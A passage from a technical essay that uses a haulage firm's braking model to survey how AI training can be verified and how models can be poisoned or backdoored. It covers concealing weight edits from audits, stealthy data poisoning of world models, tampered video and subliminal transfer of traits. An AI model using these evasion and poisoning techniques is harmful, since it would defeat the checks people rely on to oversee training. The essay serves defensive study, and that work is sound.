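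Extra data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of records it doesn't know about. Retraining a segment revealed additions as small as 5% from a different source, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. The GPT-2 run had 18, so if only one contains additions, a verifier who retrains two at random has one chance in nine of finding it. An unusually large change in the weights can help identify the segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data added in a few segments would go undetected, as would small edits to the weights, and that either could introduce a backdoor. The verifier also needs access to the data, weights and code, which a contractor may refuse to give.

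### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptographic proofs can avoid both sampling and disclosure. The trainer expresses each training step as a large set of equations that hold only if it did the arithmetic correctly, then produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. The verifier needs only the proof, a commitment to the data such as a Merkle root, and the agreed starting weights and training program, so it can check the training without seeing the records or repeating the work. To forge a proof, the trainer would have to break the underlying cryptography.

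Producing the proofs is slow for the trainer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to fine-tuning, in which a trainer adjusts an existing model, and restricts the adjustment to small add-on matrices. The paper reports that proving one step on 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, while checking the final proof takes less than 200 milliseconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one at a time would take about 1.9 to 3.6 days. The method also requires simplified arithmetic, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2–3%.

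In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) quote just under a second per update for full training of a model with 10 million parameters, and judge such methods usually too slow to be practical. That is reasonable for language models, which can have billions of parameters. But a model of one truck's braking could be far smaller than 10 million parameters, and even at a full second each, 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours. The firm might well accept that delay for a model that decides whether trucks may proceed.

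The proof does not establish anything the equations take as given. If the starting weights came from an older model, the proof covers every step since then but not the older model's training.

### Certificates from trusted hardware

A security chip can certify a computation without proving its arithmetic. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, and the start-up Mithril Security. The demonstration uses a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that most servers already contain. When the machine starts, the module records hashes of the firmware and critical system files, so that a modified system produces different values. It then ties the training code and data to the finished weights in a signed certificate, which a verifier can compare with the expected hashes. The training itself runs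 on ordinary graphics processors, so the extra computation should be far less than a zero-knowledge proof requires, although Aguirre and Millet give no measurements.

The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. In this case it also has to trust Microsoft, because the demonstration used a virtual version of the module on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system handled only fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but later acknowledge that the project doesn't yet address poisoned data. The later statement is more accurate, because a certificate, like a signature, can be valid even when the data is bad.

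They also point out that a supplier could have one model audited and then deploy another. If the truck's gate runs on the firm's own hardware, the firm can compare the hash of the installed weights with the certified one. If a supplier runs the model remotely, the firm needs evidence about each answer. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system for auditing confidential models. Arc issues receipts that link an individual prediction to the model and its training data.

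### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, from September 2026, combines a signed record of every update with occasional replays. Training consists of thousands of updates, each adjusting the weights using one batch of data. For each update, the system records fingerprints of the batch, and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. The optimiser state is the set of running totals that the training method carries from one update to the next. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record. The signing key changes after every record, so a trainer with a later key couldn't re-sign earlier records. The weights at the end of one update must match those at the start of the next, which prevents the trainer from substituting other weights between updates.

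A fingerprint of billions of weights has to be quick to compute. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix to get a sketch, then hash the sketch. In a toy version, a row has four weights, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and its sketch is half their sum, 0.4. Adding 0.2 to the first weight raises the sketch to 0.5. To hide the change, the trainer must also alter at least one other weight, for example by subtracting 0.2 from it. With $l$ random combinations per row instead of one, a change that leaves the sketch intact must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in that row. Hidden edits therefore can't be confined to a few weights, so spot checks can find them more easily.

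The fingerprints alone don't show that an update followed the declared program, so the system also replays about one update in 100. It selects these by drawing a random number from a hash of the record after the fingerprints are in place. For each replay, the system restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared program and data, and compares the sketch, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. The trainer has to commit to each result before the draw, so it can't choose to cheat only on updates that won't be replayed. The verifier also registers each run in advance and counts an aborted run as a failure, because otherwise a trainer could keep restarting until the replays happened to miss its cheating.

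Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model of 2.02 billion parameters split across two graphics processors, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system does much of its copying while the processors wait for each other, so the relative overhead could be higher on a single processor. The verifier can check the record on one ordinary processor core.

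These low overheads depend on the trainer being unable to forge the behaviour of the component that signs the records, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. The component runs on the trainer's own machine as an obfuscated program. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed. They had no full professional audit and don't claim that the component is exhaustively secure. A contractor with months and a financial motive would be a much harder test. The design also allows for a cryptographic proof instead, but Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for speed.

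### The odds of catching an invalid update

Suppose the contractor makes $k$ invalid updates, and the system replays each update with probability $p$. One invalid update escapes replay with probability $1 - p$. If the draws are independent, all $k$ escape with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

| Invalid updates | Chance of detection, 1% replayed | Chance of detection, 5% replayed |
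|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% | over 99.9% |

In Liu and Sharma's experiments, replaying 1% of updates caught almost every attack that used enough data for meaningful poisoning, but those attacks were spread evenly over the run. A contractor who packed the same data into ten updates would have only about a 10% chance of being caught. At the batch size of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, ten updates would contain about 4.9 million tokens. Later training might weaken the effect of such a short burst, but the formula gives no assurance that it would be caught.

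The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes an invalid update. This is fair for undeclared data under common optimisers such as AdamW, because different data changes the optimiser state, which the replay checks in full. A direct edit to the weights can leave that state untouched. If such an edit also leaves the sketch intact and alters 1% of the weights, only the check of a single randomly chosen weight can reveal it, and that check will succeed one time in 100. The chance of detection then falls to 0.01% per edited update, or about 3% for 300 of them. The worst-case bound that Liu and Sharma prove must cover such edits and is much weaker than the simple formula. When they tried to produce such edits by optimising a 100-million-parameter model against the published sketch, the sketch still detected every altered model they report. This is encouraging, but it covers only one method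 of attack on a small model.

Replaying the training, however many times, would not expose a problem that existed before the first update. Liu and Sharma make no claims about the starting weights and assume that a verifier who can see those weights would notice anything hidden in them. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for some simple networks, inspection can't reveal rigged starting randomness. For a model trained from scratch, the firm could close this gap by giving the contractor the random seed, or by deriving the seed from the dataset's hash as Choi and colleagues do. A contractor who starts from someone else's trained network would also need a record of that network's training.

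### Data that was used and data that was not

Proving that the firm's logs went into the model is easier than proving that nothing else did. To show that a particular log was used, the contractor can point to the batch that contained it. To show that no other data was used, the contractor has to rule out everything it might have had on its disks, so its evidence must cover every update, the starting weights and the training program. Liu and Sharma's system measures the size of the program because a large enough program could contain a hidden dataset.

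| Method | Evidence that declared data was used | Evidence that no other data was used |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint replay | Memorisation tests on a sample from each segment | Strong only for segments that the verifier retrains |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof of every step | The same proof, from the starting weights onwards |
| Trusted hardware | A hash of the dataset in the certificate | The certificate, if the certified code can read nothing else |
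| Training Witnesses | A fingerprint of every batch | Random replays, which are weak against a few invalid updates |

Proof of exclusion also shows that test data stayed out of training. If the contractor trained the model on the same stops that the firm later uses as a test, the model could score well by recalling them. In Liu and Sharma's system, the record contains a fingerprint of every short run of consecutive tokens, and a verifier can search it for passages from a test set. They say this check is available even when the trainer publishes only the weights. To confirm what the training data was, a verifier also needs access to the data. Choi and colleagues instead use the hash-derived order to choose which records to hold back, so the trainer can't pick an easy test set.

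Fingerprints find only exact copies. If the contractor resampled a test log from 100 readings per second to 50, or rounded its speeds to whole numbers, the fingerprints would no longer match, but the model could still learn the outcome of that stop. The same would be true if the training data included a recording of the stop from a second truck's sensors. The firm would have to search for near-duplicates as well, or run its test stops after the contractor has committed to the final weights.

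### From language models to environment models

Choi and colleagues, Akgül and colleagues, and Liu and Sharma all ran their experiments on language models. Parts of their methods should carry over easily to environment models. Training Witnesses can handle any training step that depends only on the current weights, optimiser state and batch, which includes the usual way of fitting a model to recorded transitions. But its search for individual passages works on tokens, so someone would have to decide what counts as a passage in a stream of speed and brake readings.

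The memorisation test is less certain to transfer. Choi and colleagues observed the effect mainly in models that saw each text once, and they expect the test may need changes for models that train on a smaller dataset many times. A braking model trained on a few thousand stops would be one of these.

Their protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or to other training where the data isn't known in advance. That excludes an environment model that learns continuously from the truck's own trips, because nobody can derive a seed from logs that don't exist yet. But Choi and colleagues offer a version for data that arrives in large batches. The firm could collect a month of trips, hash them, derive a new seed and continue training, but the gate would then run on a model up to a month out of date.

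## Poisoning attacks on environment models

Even if a contractor proves that it trained the truck's model on exactly the logs the firm supplied, the model can still be wrong because someone designed some of those logs to mislead it. Dahme misled a sound classifier this way with only 48 relabelled clips. An environment model is a more unusual target than a classifier because a planner searches through its predictions before the machine acts.

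### Why small errors are enough

In a gated system, the proposer can be a planner, a program that tries many possible actions on the environment model and picks the one with the best predicted result. Suppose the truck must always be able to stop within 30 m, and its planner drives as fast as the gate allows. On dry road the true limit is about 73 km/h. If poisoned logs make the model underestimate every stopping distance by 5%, the planner chooses 75 km/h, at which the truck needs 31.6 m to stop. A driver going 50 km/h would have 16 m to spare, so the same error would do no harm.

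Even a very rare error can decide the outcome. Suppose a planner compares 512 plans and the model scores 511 of them correctly, the best at 90 points. The remaining plan is worth 20 points, but the model gives it 95. The model's average error over all the plans is 75/512, or about 0.15 points, which would look excellent in a test report. The planner still picks the bad plan and loses 70 points, because it always takes the highest score.

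Planners usually predict several steps ahead, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested how the number of steps affects the damage from poisoning in a simulated humanoid walking task. When the planner looked three steps ahead, their attack on the model lowered the humanoid's average score from 875 to 656. At six steps, it lowered the score from 812 to 87. Looking further ahead also lowered the clean model's score, to 385 at nine steps, but poisoning caused nearly all of the loss at six steps. These figures are rough because each is an average over only ten episodes.

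### Where an attacker can get in

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* covers threats at seven stages of a system's life, from data collection to the memory and tools a deployed robot accumulates. Signed training data is relevant to only some of these stages. The table sorts attacks by entry point and shows the most that sound provenance can do against each.

| Where the attack enters | Truck example | What provenance does |
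|---|---|---|
| Stored logs, after signing | An administrator shortens recorded stops on the server | Prevents it, if the firm checks signatures before training |
| Capture, before signing | Malware in a logging unit writes false distances | Attributes it to that unit |
| Data from an outside supplier | Another fleet sells doctored logs under its own valid signature | Attributes it to the supplier |
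| Generated data | A video model produces misleading clips of braking | Attributes it, if the records name the generator and its inputs |
| A ready-made model | The firm downloads a braking model with a hidden backdoor | Misses it, unless the supplier's own training record is available |
| Experience fed back into training | The truck learns from a trip during which someone spoofed its lidar | Attributes it to the trip, if the firm keeps such logs separate |
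| Live input to the finished model | Someone puts up a misleading sign beside the road | Misses it |

The last kind of attack needs no access to the training process. In *TRAP* (2026), a visual pattern in the scene changes how a planner ranks its candidate plans, without altering the training data or weights. With ready-made models, by contrast, the attacker may be whoever trained the model. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) and *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) show that whoever trains a world model can build in a backdoor that stays inactive in ordinary use.

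Tracing poisoned data to its supplier is less useful than preventing the poisoning, but it helps the firm clean up afterwards. Once the firm knows that a supplier's logs are bad, it can find every record with that supplier's signature, remove them and retrain the model. A supplier with a reputation to protect may also hesitate to sign doctored data. But the cleanup can't start until somebody notices the problem, and a signature only identifies the key used, which may have been stolen.

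### Altering a tenth of the new data

SWAAP, an attack by Hu and colleagues, exploits the common practice of training a model on a large general dataset and then periodically updating it with data from machines in use. Their main target was TD-MPC2, a system that plans with a learned world model. The model was pretrained on a million clean transitions and then fine-tuned on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could alter only the recorded next state, and only in at most 10% of the new transitions. For the truck, the attacker would leave the recorded speed and braking command unchanged and alter the record of what happened next.

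The attacker first searches for a model whose predictions stay close to the truth but lead the planner into poor decisions. The attacker then selects and alters records so that ordinary fine-tuning pulls the developer's model towards this harmful one. The alterations stay about as large as the clean model's usual prediction errors, which makes them hard to tell from noise.

The table gives the agent's return, the total reward it collected in an episode, averaged over ten independent runs. Returns are comparable only within a row. For comparison, Hu and colleagues also tried a version that steered the model towards random errors.

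| Simulated task | Clean model | Random version | SWAAP | Loss under SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 25% |
| Hand, twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 22% |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 14% |
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 11% |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 8% |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 4% |

Across the twelve tasks in the main experiment, the loss ranged from 4% to 25%. Hu and colleagues call the damage substantial, which is accurate for the running dog but overstated for the cheetah. On the pushing task, the random version did more harm than the designed attack, so the elaborate first stage doesn't always help.

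These results come from settings that put stealth first. With a slightly looser limit on the humanoid task, altering 10% of the data cut the return from 866 to 521, and altering 30% cut it to 242. Altering 1% (50 transitions) left it at 844. These figures are less reliable than the main results because they come from repeated test episodes instead of repeated attacks, and the returns varied widely between episodes.

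The main experiments also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the victim model's design, starting weights and training objective, and can collect clean data from the same environment. This is realistic when a developer fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, but much less so for a haulage firm's private model. Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only a different model, trained on the soccer task. The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on pushing, but the spread across episodes was larger than either fall. This test also used a much looser stealth setting than the main experiments.

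Most of the experiments altered the next state in the model's internal encoding. A truck's logs hold raw sensor readings, so an attacker would have to find false readings that produce the desired encoding. Hu and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle. Their early evidence is the test with the soccer model, which altered raw observations.

Signing data at capture would stop some attackers, such as an insider with write access to the stored data or a compromised service that collects data from many machines. It would not stop an attacker who controls the signing device, for example through malware in a truck's logging unit.

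A simple consistency check can help even then. In a continuous log, the state after one transition is also the state before the next, so it appears twice. An attacker who changes only one copy leaves a mismatch that a short program can find. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a version of SWAAP that changes both copies. With 5% of the humanoid data altered, this version still lowered the return to 784, from 868 for the clean model. They consider it weaker than the ordinary version because the attacker has less freedom.

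### What inspection of the data catches

One way to detect poisoned records is to compare each new record with a trusted older model's prediction. Hu and colleagues tested a detector of this kind based on CUSUM, a standard method. The detector goes through a recorded trajectory, adds up the amounts by which the discrepancies exceed their normal level, and raises an alarm if the running total gets too high. This can reveal a series of small errors that would each look harmless alone.

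The detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On the pushing task, the AUC was 0.864 against a crude, poorly hidden version of the attack. At the chosen alarm level, the detector caught 20 of 50 poisoned trajectories and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 clean ones. Against the stealthy version, the AUC was 0.509, hardly better than chance, and the detector caught 4 of 50 with the same 3 false alarms. But the stealthy attack lowered the return on this task by only 8%, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could do severe damage there without being noticed.

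Discarding suspicious records can increase the damage from poisoning. The TRIM method drops the records that disagree most with the trusted model and trains on the rest. In one test on the humanoid task, the return under attack was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed good records and kept the poisoned ones. This would be expected when poison is made to resemble typical data, since the records that disagree most with the trusted model may then be genuine but unusual. In the truck's case, such a filter might discard the few real emergency stops.

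The poisoning was easier to detect in the trained model than in the data. On the pushing task, the altered dataset looked almost exactly as noisy as the clean one, but the model's average prediction error in operation rose from 8.0% to 17.1% of the size of the state it was predicting. For the running dog, it rose from 5.2% to 6.4%. Hu and colleagues regard monitoring in operation as a late defence, because the harm may come first. The firm could compare predictions with outcomes earlier by driving new test stops with instruments it trusts. These tests have to include the manoeuvres the planner will choose, since errors on other manoeuvres may be much smaller.

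Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP against a few standard detectors, none designed with this attack in mind, and they don't claim it would defeat every detector. A defender who knew the method might be better at detecting it, though an attacker who knew the detector might also be better at evading it.

### Safe-looking video that misleads a world model

An attacker can poison the input to a world model instead of its training data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who use a finished world model to produce more training data for robots. The developer buys video of people operating a robot by remote control and gives a few frames to the world model, which generates new scenes from them. In the attack, the seller slightly alters the frames. The original video shows safe behaviour and would train a safe robot.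 The alterations take effect only when the developer feeds the frames to the world model, which then generates a dangerous scene.

A check of the world model's training data would find nothing wrong, because the attacker did not alter that data. The provider's signature on the video would also be valid, because the provider altered the video before signing it. Provenance helps only if the developer records which source clip led to which generated scene. Once somebody notices a bad scene, the developer can use that record to trace it to the provider.

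For their main test, Rathbun and colleagues used Cosmos-Predict 2.5, an open world model from Nvidia that generates video from images and a written instruction. They gave it simulated scenes in which a robot arm had to pick up a harmless object while a dangerous one lay nearby. In one scene, the instruction was to put a toy in a gift box, and the attack was meant to make the robot in the video pack a bomb or a gun instead. The researchers judged the videos by eye, with 20 attacked videos for each combination of object, camera angle and type of instruction. The table shows the attack's success rates averaged over nine dangerous objects.

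| Camera angle | Attack, vague instruction | Attack, specific instruction | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the model | 42% | 26% | 1% |
| Familiar from its training | 15% | 4% | 1% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages. With an unfamiliar camera angle and a vague instruction, the attack succeeded every time with the gun but only 5% of the time with a bottle of oil. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that world models are easiest to manipulate when they are uncertain about the scene or the task. A developer who relies on a world model to fill gaps in its data will therefore often use it where it is most vulnerable. The unfamiliar angle differed only slightly from the familiar one, and a provider can choose such angles when recording the video.

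They didn't manage to train a dangerous robot this way. The generated videos sometimes showed impossible grasps or objects appearing from nowhere, and the software meant to turn the videos into robot commands didn't work on the new scenes. Like Hu and colleagues, they also assumed full access to the victim's world model. They allowed fairly large changes to the frames and expect later attacks to be subtler.

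A second attack did reach a finished controller, though in a much simpler setting. It targets world models that predict the next state from an action, the kind a gate would use. Rathbun and colleagues trained a controller inside one such model, the small DINO-WM, to steer around a wall. They altered 5% of the starting images so that, when a certain trigger was visible, the model's predictions broke down unless the controller chose the attacker's preferred action. The controller therefore learned to choose that action when the trigger appeared. In the original simulator, it performed as well as an untouched controller until it encountered the trigger, then ran into a corner. The result held across five training runs.

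Some world models resist this attack better than others. It failed on r2Dreamer, which kept predicting plausible states even when its input was pure noise. Influencing controllers trained in that model required altering 25% of the starting images and also exploiting the model's own estimates of how good each state was. Having to alter that much data makes the attack much less practical. But predicting plausible states from pure noise is also a concern in a model meant to predict what will happen on the road.

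The attacks were also hard to detect by inspecting the generated videos. Nvidia's safety filter for Cosmos failed to flag them, or even a direct request to pick up a handgun. Rathbun and colleagues gave another AI model, Qwen3-VL, 90 videos of the robot picking up the dangerous object, and it labelled only 60 correctly. One reason may be that the dangerous object often turned into the requested one partway through the video. In one case, a cheese grater became a steak just before the arm picked it up, so a viewer who saw only the end would think the robot had followed its instruction.

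The truck would face a similar risk if the firm bought dashcam clips from other fleets and used a video model to turn them into scenes of braking in rain. If the clips were doctored, trucks in the generated scenes could stop too quickly, and an environment model trained on those scenes would learn stopping distances that are too short. Nobody has demonstrated this attack, but each step resembles something developers already do.

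### How few records an attacker needs

Research on language models suggests that a large dataset does not protect a model from a few poisoned records. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they conclude that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. This simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

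If something similar held for driving logs, larger datasets would make poison harder to find without making it less effective. Suppose 250 records out of $N$ are bad and an auditor inspects $m$ of them at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad record is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{N}\right)^m.$$

If an attacker poisons about 250 records in a dataset of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If the dataset has a million records, the chance is only 22%, and an auditor would have to inspect about 12,000 to raise it to 95%. The auditor would then still have to recognise the record as poisoned.

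The evidence from environment models is more mixed. Hu and colleagues kept the number of altered transitions at 500 and increased the fine-tuning data from 5,000 transitions to 25,000. The humanoid's return under attack rose from 521 to 679, compared with 866 for the clean model. Five times as much data undid a little under half of the damage, but altering 2% of the data still reduced the return by about a fifth. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Hu and colleagues lowered the general performance of a model that already worked, while the other study involved planting a backdoor in models trained from scratch.

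Signatures could help by letting the firm limit how much any one source contributes. If every logging unit has its own key, the firm can cap the number of records it accepts from each, so an attacker who wants to supply 250 records would have to compromise several units. Some training methods also have guarantees that hold if the amount of poisoned data stays below a known limit.

### Harmless-looking data from a biased source

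Another finding from language models suggests that where data comes from can matter even when its content looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The numbers contained no reference to owls, and other language models couldn't reliably find signs of the trait when the researchers had them search the data.

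The effect largely disappeared when the model that wrote the numbers and the model that learned from them had different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models have the same starting weights, a small enough training step on one model's outputs moves the other model towards it, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. The proof isn't specific to language, and they saw a similar effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

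Those experiments didn't test environment models, but developers do use one learned model to generate training examples for another, and the two may well share a base model. If a flawed braking model generated thousands of ordinary-looking dry-road stops, a new model built from the same starting weights might also pick up some of its flaws on wet roads. An inspector who read every generated stop would have no reason to reject any of them. From a record naming the generator, the inspector could at least learn which model to test and whether it shared starting weights with the new one. This is an advantage of provenance over inspection, although the record is useful only if somebody already suspects the generator or decides to examine it.

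### False approvals at the gate

These experiments all measured how badly an agent or a generated robot behaved, and none included a gate, for which the most serious error is approving an unsafe action. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* proposes measuring this error as the rate at which a checker predicts that an action is safe and it turns out to be unsafe. To calculate this rate, a developer has to log the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the actual outcome for each action. According to the survey, no public benchmark provides such logs.

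The survey describes four ways to make a safety-checking world model approve something dangerous. An attacker can give it false information about the current situation, corrupt its predictions, change the rules it applies, or make it overconfident. Poisoned training data can corrupt its predictions and its confidence. In the survey's example of false information, a sticker near a glass door hides the door from a mobile robot's checker, which then approves a path through it. This attack would work even if every record in the checker's training set were genuine.

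The survey recommends provenance for training data as one of several defences. Others include comparing different sensors, using several models whose disagreement signals uncertainty, and putting a separate safety controller between the planner and the motors. For models that learn while in use, it advises developers to keep the machine's own logs, human corrections, simulated data and trusted test data apart. The firm could then test each update to the truck's model on stops that an attacker on the road could not have influenced.

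## What authentic data guarantees where there is plenty of it

The haulage firm has thousands of records from ordinary driving on dry roads. For those conditions, it can use the number of recorded stops to calculate a statistical limit on how often the model is wrong. The calculation assumes that the records came from the trucks and that the firm sampled them in a known way. Provenance is evidence for that assumption, and its value can be quantified.

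### What 10,000 genuine stops establish

Suppose the firm picks 10,000 dry-road stops at random, none of them used in training, and counts how often a truck needed at least a metre more than the model predicted. Call the observed share $\hat p$ and the true long-run share $p$. If the records are genuine and independent of each other, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

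$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the right-hand side is 0.0195. If 200 of the stops (2%) overran, the true rate is at most 3.95%. This bound requires no knowledge of braking physics or of how the model works. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression to bound a whole distribution at once. For the truck, a single margin of 0.0195 would cover the share of stops shorter than 10 m, 14 m and every other distance.

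Suppose an attacker could have altered up to 1% of the records. They might have turned 100 bad stops into good ones, which would shift the observed share by 0.01, so the margin widens to 0.0295. The table gives the margin in percentage points, again with $\delta = 0.001$.

| Records | None altered | Up to 0.1% altered | Up to 1% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.16 | 6.26 | 7.16 |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.95 |
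| 100,000 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 1.19 |

Collecting more data reduces sampling error but not the error due to alteration. About 38,000 unaltered records give a margin of one percentage point, which is smaller than any number of records can give if 1% of them may have been altered. If 100 of 10,000 records may have been altered, they give the same margin as about 4,400 unaltered ones.

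Integrity matters even more when the logs show no failures. If none of 10,000 genuine stops overran, the firm can be 99.9% confident that the true rate is below 0.07%. If 100 of the records may be false, all 100 of those stops could have overrun, and the limit rises to about 1.35%, almost 20 times as high.

Someone still has to justify the figure for how many records could be false. For changes made before signing, the firm can do this by capping the number of records from each truck. If 100 trucks supply 100 stops each, one compromised logging unit can affect at most 1% of the data. The firm should also commit to its random selection before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, an employee could choose the 10,000 most flattering stops, and every signature would still be valid.

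### Why related records count for less

A truck that takes 100 readings per second records about 220 transitions in a 2.2-second stop, but they all describe the same stop. Separate stops can be related too. If one truck has worn tyres, all its stops will tend to be long.

Suppose the 10,000 stops came from 50 trucks, with 200 stops each. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations such a sample is worth with the formula

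$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of records per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two records from the same group. A modest correlation of 0.1 reduces the 10,000 stops to the equivalent of about 480, and the margin grows from 1.95 to roughly 8.9 percentage points. If the firm can't estimate the correlation, it can treat each truck's average as a single observation. This is safe however closely a truck's stops resemble each other, but with only 50 observations the margin is 27.6 points.

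Integrity checks can't make related records independent. But a good provenance record shows which truck, driver and day each stop came from, so an analyst can group the stops correctly. Without those details, an analyst could treat the same 10,000 stops as independent, and the firm would claim a margin of error less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

### The limit on learning from corrupted examples

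The figures so far are for testing a finished model. Corrupted data also limits how accurate a model can become, as Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved for models that sort cases into two classes. In their setting, an adversary replaces each training example with some fixed probability. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. If the learner must get its error rate below $\epsilon$ whatever the mix of cases, it can't reliably do so once the probability of corruption reaches

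$$\frac{\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}.$$

The limit is about 9.1% for a target error of 10% and about 0.99% for a target error of 1%, and neither more data nor a better algorithm can raise it.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. In a version with trucks, a learner must predict which stops will succeed. Under both of two possible rules, trucks stop in time on asphalt but not on ice. Under rule A, they also stop in time on gravel but not on cobbles, and under rule B, they stop in time on cobbles but not on gravel. The learner receives 1,100 examples of successful stops, of which 100 are false.

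| Examples of successful stops | Asphalt | Gravel | Cobbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A: genuine | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Rule A: added by the attacker | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rule B: genuine | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Rule B: added by the attacker | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Under either rule, the learner sees 900 stops on asphalt, 100 on gravel and 100 on cobbles. The attacker does the same with the examples of failed stops. The learner can only guess between the rules, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the genuine successes. The false records are 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%, which is exactly the limit for a 10% target.

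This is a worst case. When the errors are random label flips, some learning methods can tolerate error rates approaching 50%. But Kearns and Li point out that ordinary hardware faults can also corrupt data unpredictably, so the absence of an attacker doesn't guarantee mild errors.

They also show that if the learner chooses from a finite set of rules and the corruption rate is below $\epsilon/4$, where $\epsilon$ is the target error rate, the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample will very probably meet the target. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing. For a 1% target, corruption below 0.25% is tolerable in principle, while 0.99% is not. Between those rates, the number of examples needed can grow quickly. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, one term in the minimum number of examples is proportional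 to $\epsilon/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the corruption rate and the limit, so halving that distance quadruples the term.

Another weakness of a fleet's logs is that they consist almost entirely of successful stops. Kearns and Li show that learning from only one kind of example can be much more vulnerable to corrupted data. When a rule requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold together, such as "dry road and sound tyres and light load", and the learner sees only successful examples, the tolerable corruption rate is below $\epsilon/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of possible conditions and $\epsilon$ is the target error rate. For 11 conditions and a 10% target error rate, that is less than 1%. Well-documented failures from a test track could therefore be more useful to the firm than another million successful stops.

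### Many models and a vote

A certified defence guarantees that no change to the training data up to a stated size could have altered a given answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains this guarantee by splitting the training set into separate parts and training a model on each. A hash of each record determines its part, so changing one record can't move the others. The models answer by voting. Adding or deleting a record affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote.

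For example, suppose 50 braking models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on whether the truck can stop within 30 m, with ties counting as a refusal. If 41 vote yes and 9 vote no, an attacker who flips 15 yes votes leaves the result at 26 to 24, still a yes. Adding or deleting one record changes at most one vote, so the approval survives any 15 additions or deletions. Altering a record amounts to deleting one and adding another, which can change two votes, so the guarantee covers seven altered records.

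Levine and Feizi tested the method on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The table shows the largest attack under which at least half of the test images are provably still classified correctly. The last column is for a second version of the method, which assumes that the attacker can change only the labels.

| Dataset | Training images | Any additions or deletions (accuracy) | Label changes only (accuracy) |
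|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 509 (93.4%) | 645 (93.9%) |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 20 (89.2%) | 176 (95.8%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9 (70.2%) | 392 (89.0%) |

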